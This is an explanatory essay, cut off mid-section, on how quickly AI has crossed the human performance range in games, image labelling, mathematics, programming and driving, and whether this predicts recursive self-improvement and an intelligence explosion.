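# Why AI has repeatedly gone from failing at a task to superhuman quickly, and whether this predicts recursive self-improvement

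## The claim and its two steps

In several fields, artificial intelligence (AI) systems failed for years, became barely competent, and soon afterwards surpassed every human. Mathematics is the most recent case. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes its progress in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. In 2023 a language model (a system that learns to continue a text by training on huge amounts of text) could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could solve hardly any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each have a million-dollar prize.

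AI research is also something people do, mostly at computers, and until recently AI systems were bad at it, so it may be the next task at which AI overtakes people. It differs from other tasks because a system that does it well produces better AI systems, which might then do it even better. People who draw this inference expect AI progress to become self-accelerating.

Research taste, meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, looks like the hardest part of AI research to automate. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, raises the possibility that taste will follow the same pattern, with AI failing at it for a while and then getting good at it, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

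### Two steps that need different evidence

The inference runs together two claims:

- Step one: AI will soon pass the best humans at AI research, as it did at other tasks.
- Step two: AI progress will then feed on itself, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner.

Patel thinks AI will match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He then expects automated research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

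The history of other tasks is at least relevant to step one. We can look at how long AI took to surpass people at chess or image recognition, what made the transition fast, and whether AI research has the same features. We can also test AI systems on research directly. Hardly any of this is relevant to step two. When a program became the best Go player in the world, it did not become any good at designing learning algorithms. The closest thing to a loop in the history of games is self-play, where a system learns by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But people wrote the learning procedure, and it doesn't change however strong the player gets.

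Some made-up numbers show why the first step doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose AI has already passed every human researcher, and its first doubling of AI efficiency takes a year. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about four and a half years, and any number of further doublings would take at most about six more months in total. If each doubling instead takes 25% longer than the last, the first ten take 33 years. Both cases start with the same superhuman AI. The pace depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, which a test of its research skill can't measure.

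*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes this balance with one number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and stays steady if r is exactly 1.

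The AI researcher J. S. Hall makes the same point purely by logic. He asks the reader to suppose that humans can, given enough time, build an artificial intellect equal to a human. That intellect could then build another at the same level. It doesn't follow that either could improve without limit, since the intellects built this way could all be equal to a human.

Step two can also begin without step one, since some feedback can start well before AI passes the best researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) deliberately includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, the company's staff would spend their time setting directions while Claude did the rest, and progress would still compound. Evidence that AI lacks taste therefore weakens the case for step one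 but does not fully rule out step two.

Most current critics dispute only one of the steps. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes the first. He accepts that AI has become strong at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, but denies that this strength extends to everything else self-improvement would need. The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already superhuman in narrow areas but disputes the second step. He calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. By contrast, Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, think the preliminary evidence shows that a runaway is possible, and they want governments to prepare for one.

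### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's ladder

The idea is much older than these systems. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote, in a passage that Ord reprints, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave people far behind.

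The first step in Good's argument, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is close to true by definition. The second step, that an intelligence explosion would follow, also depends on how much better the new machines are, how long they take to design, and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Good doesn't argue for this step and says only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

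Good's condition is also far more demanding than the one people argue about now, because his machine must beat everyone at everything before the explosion starts. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that AI is still worse than people at almost all work, but argues that this doesn't matter much because a system with a narrow talent for AI research would produce advances in AI generally, and broad abilities would follow.

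Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement", spent more time than Good on whether the process keeps going. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve its own code. He separated two kinds of process:

- In a weakly self-improving process, the thing making the improvements stays roughly constant while its products pile up. Human culture is his example. Knowledge helped people find more knowledge, and growth was exponential, but the brains doing the finding hardly changed.
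- In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements flow back into the improver.

Strong self-improvement can still stall. To test for this, Yudkowsky poses what he calls the ladder question: does climbing one rung reveal enough new improvements to reach the next? For an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, the answer is no. It works with more detail and persistence than any human programmer could sustain, but it applies a fixed set of routines and stops once it has used up the opportunities they can find.

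Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go afterwards. He was much surer of a claim closer to step one, that there was no reason to expect AI to spend long at the human level. He argued that this level is just where evolution happened to produce the first creatures able to build computers, and that it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped exactly there. Because this argument relies on the absence of a barrier at the human level, it doesn't depend on a historical record of AI surpassing people at anything, and little such record existed in 2002.

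In a 2008 discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about step two. He argued that recursion should either "flatline or blow up", since only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. A commenter objected that repeated effort in a single field normally brings shrinking returns, so that constant output requires exponentially growing resources, and that an AI working on itself would face the same problem. People still disagree about roughly this point. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions.

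### A program that rewrites itself, or a laboratory

Recursive self-improvement, in current usage, means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress driven by that process, with years of advances arriving in months or less. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. Ord includes cases where it only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out.

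Ord's definition also covers two different ideas of what does the improving and what gets improved. The older idea is the seed AI, a program that edits its own files and restarts as a more intelligent program. One participant in the 2008 discussion imagined an AI that understood every line of its own code so completely that it could change itself without trial and error.

The abilities of a current language model sit in billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. A training algorithm sets them by running through a great many examples and adjusting the numbers a little each time, so that the output moves closer to what the developers want. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the system tries things and the algorithm adjusts it toward whatever scored well. This is easiest on checkable tasks, where a computer can mark an answer right or wrong automatically and with little computation.

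To get a better model, someone has to think of a better training recipe, test it in experiments and run the training again on many chips. Researchers measure these inputs as effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A method that reaches the same result with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of the same chips.

The realistic version of recursive self-improvement is a laboratory whose AI does the research. Chan and colleagues describe a two-part loop in which AI systems that are good at research act as extra research staff, and the enlarged staff produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Physical and practical limits can slow this loop. Experiments need chips, some tasks may resist automation, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the self-editing program, a change takes effect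 as soon as the program restarts, but we can't assume a laboratory would improve that quickly without further argument. Chan and colleagues offer some arguments for fast improvement, including that developers can keep improving a model after its main training instead of waiting for a new one.

### The human range and three clocks

The human range is the span of performance on a task from a beginner to the best human. In chess, it runs from a rating of about 800 to about 2800, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Crossing time is the calendar time AI takes to go from beginner level to above the best human.

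Accounts of sudden progress often measure different periods, which can greatly change the result. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that Go programs went from worse than heavily handicapped children to better than any human in twenty years, and from never having beaten a professional to crushing a world champion in six months. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a figure of more than thirty years. These figures don't contradict each other, because they start from different moments. There are three ways to measure the time.

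The field clock starts when people first try to make a machine do the task. For Go, it ran for 49 years, from the first program in 1968 to 2017, Grace's date for superhuman play. Her crossing time is thirty-odd years because it leaves out the early years below beginner level, and programs had passed human beginners by 1987 at the latest.

The method clock starts when the approach that eventually wins first appears. The six-month figure is roughly the time on this clock for AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It is a poor guide to crossing time because AlphaGo was already at professional level when the six months began, so it had already passed through most of the human range.

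The training clock measures the time it takes to train one system. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by self-play, and it won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player in May. Such a system passes through the whole range of human skill in a single training run, which for games can take hours or days. These short times make progress sound as if it were already an explosion.

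The three clocks differ just as widely for AI research. The field clock has been running for more than forty years, since Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb. The training clock has been running for months, and the method clock for about two years if it starts with AI agents that write and run code on their own. Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, when Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code. By May 2026 the share was above 80%.

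The method clock would be the most useful one for predicting how soon step one will happen, but it can only be started in hindsight. Go programmers spent decades on methods that never beat the best humans, and until a program does, nobody can be certain that the current method will. The training clock matters more for step two, because if each cycle of the loop needs a full training run, the cycle takes at least as long as the run.

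## How long AI took to pass human performance in games, images, mathematics and programming

Most of the measured crossing times come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI. In 2020 its researchers Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa looked at tasks on which machines had caught up with people. For each task, they tried to find when a machine first performed as well as a human beginner and when one first matched the best human for whom they could find a score. Five rows of the table use their dates. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a review modelled on their work, supplies the poker row, and the last two rows use published scores from mathematics problems and programming contests.

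| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Best-human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1951 | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 or earlier | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | 1968 | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| Limit poker | by 1983 | 1997 (already above average) | 2015 | 18 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | about 21 years |
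| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | by 1998 | 2012 | 2015 (a trained volunteer) | 3 years |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 (one Olympiad medallist) | about 2 years |
| Programming contests | before 2022 | 2022 (the median contestant) | 2025 | about 3.5 years |

"Best human" means a world champion in some rows and a patient volunteer in others. Several of the early dates are only slightly better than guesses.

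### Board games, poker and StarCraft

Chess has the best scale for measuring progress, the Elo rating, which is computed from a player's results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing of the human range from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Garry Kasparov, was at 2851.

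AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing in chess to when computers' ratings passed those of the best humans. Many people would instead choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, which would make the crossing 40 years. But one short match doesn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The start date is much less certain. It comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. If the second graph is right, the crossing took more than 55 years, which is still about half a century.

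The same figures show no sign that progress in chess programs stalled or sharply accelerated when they passed the world champion. The best programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year between 2006 and July 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. These rates are too rough to compare closely, since they average over long periods and the later ratings come mostly from programs playing other programs.

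Draughts has no such scale, and the evidence for its early dates is indirect. Christopher Strachey wrote the first draughts program in 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in 1956. The best evidence that it played at beginner level is that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after the company demonstrated it to shareholders. By 1962 Samuel's program had beaten Robert Nealey. IBM billed him as a former Connecticut champion, but he didn't win that title until four years later.

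The end date is uncertain too. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook took the title without ever having beaten him. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* calls its own data somewhat unreliable, but an error of several years at either end would make little difference to a crossing of three to four decades.

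The short first stage is doubtful for StarCraft, a fast computer strategy game released in 1998. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) assumes that people could write a program able to beat a new player from the start, based on private conversations with people who write such programs. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had finished around 13th in that year's championship circuit. The 21 years (20 if one subtracts the dates) are therefore the time taken to beat a strong professional, not the very best players. Part of AlphaStar's advantage may also have come from giving commands faster than a human hand can.

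Poker programs also took a long time to go from average to best. The University of Alberta's Loki played limit Texas Hold 'Em better than an average player in 1997. In 2015 the same university's Cepheus played the two-player version so close to perfectly that no opponent could expect to beat it. No-limit poker, where players can bet any amount, is harder to compute, but programs went from near professional level to well above it in two years. In 2015 Carnegie Mellon's Claudico finished slightly behind four professionals, which the organisers counted as a statistical tie. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that developers almost always tested poker programs against professionals or other programs, so nobody knows when they passed weaker players.

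### Photographs

The shortest time AI Impacts found for AI to go from beginner to expert human performance was on ImageNet, but this result depends heavily on who counts as a beginner and who counts as an expert. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. In its annual contest, programs had five guesses to identify each photograph's category out of 1,000. Every team got at least a quarter of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 2011. In 2012, a neural network now known as AlexNet cut the error rate to 15.3%, or 16.4% without some extra training images. In 2015, a much deeper network, ResNet, reached 4.5%.

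*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) based its beginner level on five people, a mix of AI Impacts staff and friends. Their accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%, so AlexNet beat the typical beginner but not the best one. The expert level came from the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred images and then labelled 1,500 more. That person's error rate was 5.1%.

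On ImageNet, AI therefore took three years to go from a 19% error rate to 5%, an improvement one person could make with some weeks of practice. Chess players spend decades getting from beginner to grandmaster, and the best emerge from competition among millions. Nobody competes at naming dog breeds from photographs, so the best human performance on ImageNet is probably much worse than it would be if people did it professionally. AI can cross a narrow human range quickly even if the technology improves at an ordinary rate.

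Different definitions give different dates for the same contest. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines beginner level as about twice the human error rate and superhuman level as half the human rate. By those definitions, AI went from beginner to superhuman in four years (2013 to 2017), which still supports the conclusion that progress in this contest was fast.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that doctors diagnose from photographs. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it. That was three times as long as the ImageNet systems took, even though the retinopathy systems had only the top end of the human range to cover.

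### Go on three clocks

Go is the example people most often give of sudden progress. It is also one of the slowest crossings in the table.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Grace estimates that programs reached beginner level by 1987 at the latest, based on a Go wiki and informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest early programs. Fotland warns that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

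Progress after that was embarrassingly slow. A stronger Go player can let a weaker one place extra stones before play begins, usually nine at most. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave Fotland's program 29 stones and still won.

Go programs improved faster from 2006, when Rémi Coulom and others began to judge a position by having the computer play it out to the end thousands of times, partly at random, and counting the wins. In 2008 a program using this approach, MoGo, beat a professional after receiving a nine-stone handicap. By 2013 another, Crazy Stone, needed four stones. Programs were improving steadily within the upper part of the human range before DeepMind began working on Go, although few people outside Go noticed.

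DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and evaluate positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reported that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

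A match victory has the same weakness in Go as in chess, and Grace addresses it using Elo ratings. The October 2017 version scored 89% against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 points. If the May version would have won only 11% of a long series against Ke Jie, it would have been about 363 points below him, and the October version would have been level with him. The May version had won all three of its games against Ke Jie, so it was surely better than that, which makes 2017 a safe date for superhuman play.

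That October version was AlphaGo Zero, and the shortest times come from its training. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules, so it began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. The 89% score came from a larger network that trained for 40 days.

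The same achievement took 49 years on the field clock. On the method clock, it took about eleven years counting from search by random playouts, or two or three counting from neural networks combined with search. On the training clock, it took a day and a half, but that excludes almost all the work, because people had already invented and tested the learning procedure and gathered the computers to run it. A few weeks later, DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. People had taken 49 years to bring chess programs from a beginner's level to a champion's.

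### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Computers have proved theorems since 1956, when the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 theorems from a textbook of formal logic. For most of the next seven decades, such programs were useful to specialists but did not rival mathematicians. The rapid progress came from language models.

In 2021, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues) introduced 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The best language model tested got 6.9% of the test problems right. For a crude human range, among the few people tested, a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

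Jacob Steinhardt, one of the dataset's creators, had paid professional forecasters to predict the best score a year ahead, and they expected about 13%. In June 2022 Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text, scored 50%, which was higher than the doctoral student's score.

In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, which was trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 94.8% on a sample of the MATH problems, above the gold medallist's score. The improvement was even larger on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May, solved an average of 1.8 of its 15 problems, while o1 solved 11.1. Patel's remark that models in 2024 could hardly do high-school competition problems was true of that exam in the spring but not by the autumn.

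The International Mathematical Olympiad asks for full proofs of six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Unlike contestants, they had help from people, who translated the problems into a formal language for them. One solution took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

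A year later, in 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35, the minimum for gold. This time they read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. Some of the teenagers in the competition scored higher, so the models had not yet matched the best contestants.

**2026.** AI moved from contest problems, which have known answers, to unsolved ones. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and a website tracks which are still open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several of them, but it had found solutions that people had already published. In January 2026 GPT-5.2, working with a proof-writing system called Aristotle, settled problem 728, a question about which products of factorials divide one another, and a computer checked the proof. Erdős problems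 vary widely in difficulty, and many had never received much attention.

In the autumn of 2026, AI produced proofs that settled two of the Millennium Prize problems. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The other was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove it before AI did in November 2026.

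AI took about two years to go from the lower to the higher score of the two people who sat the MATH test, and a little over four years to go from Minerva's score to proving theorems that no human had managed to prove. The second period has no clear end point, because research mathematics has no rating list. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can do something the best humans had failed to do, but not how it compares with them at the rest of the job, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

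### Programming, measured in human hours

Programming has no rating that covers language models from the first to the current ones, because most tests are too hard for old models or too easy for new ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks. The shortest took a person a few seconds or less. In one three-second task, the person identifies which of four files is a shell script from its name. In another, which takes about an hour, the person works out from examples how to convert data files, then writes a program to do it. An eight-hour task is to make a financial testing tool run 30 times faster. A computer can score every task.

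METR then paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

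Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$. Two numbers are fitted for each model: $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$, the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than $h$. So a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 80% of twelve-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, on about 20% of five-hour tasks.

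The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually several times less than a human would. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

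| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

The GPT-2 figure is from the original paper. The next five are from a revision by METR (2026) that enlarged the set to 228 tasks. These five are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements about five weeks later. The last row is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new and harder tasks.

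METR needed new tasks because the models had become too capable for the old ones to measure. By May 2026 it was warning that the older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Even before that, it had little data on long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon could have been anywhere from about three to twelve hours.

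The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. In the January revision, the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Growth clearly sped up around 2024, but these estimates cover different periods and tasks and don't show further acceleration since then.

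They don't show a slowdown either. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would probably slow to the older rate of doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and this would get harder once it used a large share of their computing power. No such slowdown had appeared by November 2026. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes a little under five doublings, or about 17 months at the November rate.

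Independent reanalyses mostly support the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), added the uncertainty about human times that METR had left out. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed less because underestimating every task's length by half would halve every model's horizon without changing the number of doublings between two models.

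An error that affected long tasks more than short ones would be worse, because it would distort the estimated growth rate. For instance, if METR's strongest people did its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

The record may instead overstate progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks of each length are for AI, and found almost no difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model that can do two-minute tasks can nearly do 30-minute ones, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This can't explain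 the growth from one hour to 27 hours, which is all above the range where difficulty barely changes.

A bigger problem with reading "27 hours" as three days of an employee's work is that the people METR timed were new to each task, as a contractor would be. When Kwa and colleagues tried a few real jobs from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's success rate matched what the contractors' times would predict. The sample was small, but at that ratio a 27-hour task would take someone who knows the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

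The tasks are also tidier than most work. Models did worse on tasks with unclear feedback or missing information, but improved on them about as fast as on the others. In November METR added some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

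Programming contests can show when AI passed human performance, unlike a time horizon, which has no upper limit. In February 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked around the middle of the field on Codeforces, a contest site where the median contestant is well beyond a beginner. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest within the contest's time limit, while the best human team solved 11. AI went from the middle of the field to the top in about three and a half years, on clearly stated problems whose solutions could be checked automatically.

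### Whether recent crossings are shorter

Almost without exception, the later AI reached beginner level at a task, the less time it then took to pass human performance. It took more than 30 years for tasks where it reached beginner level in the 1950s, about 20 for those from the late 1990s, and two to four for those since 2012.

Some of this fall comes from how the table was built. If AI entered the human range on a task in 2012, the crossing can have taken at most 14 years by now, so the table could not include a slow recent one. The human ranges also got narrower. The chess row runs from a novice to a world champion, whereas the MATH row runs between two people, one of whom was already a doctoral student. Chess would look much faster too if its row ran only from a good club player to a grandmaster.

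But a narrower range can't fully explain why AI recently crossed the human range faster in mathematics and programming than in board games. Within six years, language models went from failing most high-school competition problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a wider range than the one in chess.

The time between a method's first respectable results and programs using it beating the best humans has shortened. In chess, it was nearly as long as the whole history of the field, because the programs that beat grandmasters still searched through moves, as the programs of the 1950s had. In mathematics, it was about five years. The total time from the start of work in a field has not shortened, since people worked on machine Go for 49 years and on machine mathematics for 70.

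Measured by training time, recent systems have taken longer to pass human performance. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and, after three days of training, won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The largest language models can train for three months or more, but they learn to do mathematics, write software and much else in that time, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned only Go.

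## Slow cases, and the bias in choosing examples

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, the index to the group's case studies, lists chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diabetic retinopathy. Machines have caught up with people, or come close, on all five. If AI had become barely competent at some task and then stayed there for forty years, the task would be missing from the list because the researchers would have had no crossing time to measure. Driving, reading medical scans and housework all looked for a long time like tasks of this kind. In each, an early success led people to expect quick mastery that didn't come.

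### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set off and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went furthest, a little over seven miles, before it slid off a hairpin bend and got stuck. DARPA ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, and all but one of the 23 entrants got further than the best vehicle had in 2004.

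Two years later, six vehicles finished a course through a mock town with moving traffic. Google hired some of the engineers and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Waymo first let the general public ride without a human driver in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than 17 years after Stanford won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless cars.

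Early demonstrations of self-driving cars were misleading because most miles are easy. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while its makers worked the pedals and steered the other 50 miles or so. Based on Waymo's safety figures, human drivers in its cities have a crash that injures someone about once every 260,000 miles. A car that got through 99.99% of its miles without such a crash would have one every 10,000 miles, or 26 times as often as people do.

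Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in some American cities. Waymo was open to the public in 14 of them by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Its cars gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, according to state regulator's data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles had no passenger in the car. The fleet is still small, at about 4,000 cars, but *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to make it five times larger in 14 months.

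Waymo compares its cars' crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, an 82% reduction (roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025). Up to March 2026, they had 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a 94% reduction (about three crashes instead of 50).

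Waymo does this research itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company has to report crashes to federal regulators, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer-reviewed. A peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, summarised in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. However, the cars have an easier job than human drivers in general, since they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

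About twenty years passed between driverless cars first finishing the desert race and good evidence that they crash less than people. StarCraft and poker took about as long, and Go and chess took much longer. Driving looks slow compared with the tasks AI has learned since 2012 and with what people promised. Even now, driverless cars are compared with an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, whereas a chess program had to beat the world champion. Given the 82% reduction, Waymo's cars are probably safer than most careful drivers too, but these figures aren't enough to be sure.

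Waymo has grown quickly since its cars began to work without a driver. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek projected a million a week by early 2026 if that pace continued. The pace probably slowed. California accounts for a little over half of Waymo's miles, and its rides in September 2026 work out to about 357,000 a week, which suggests the total was still below a million.

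### Medical scans

Geoffrey Hinton supervised the students who built AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this prediction as a miss. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis.

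He has turned out to be partly right about image analysis. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet) reports on a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Half the women had the standard Swedish reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

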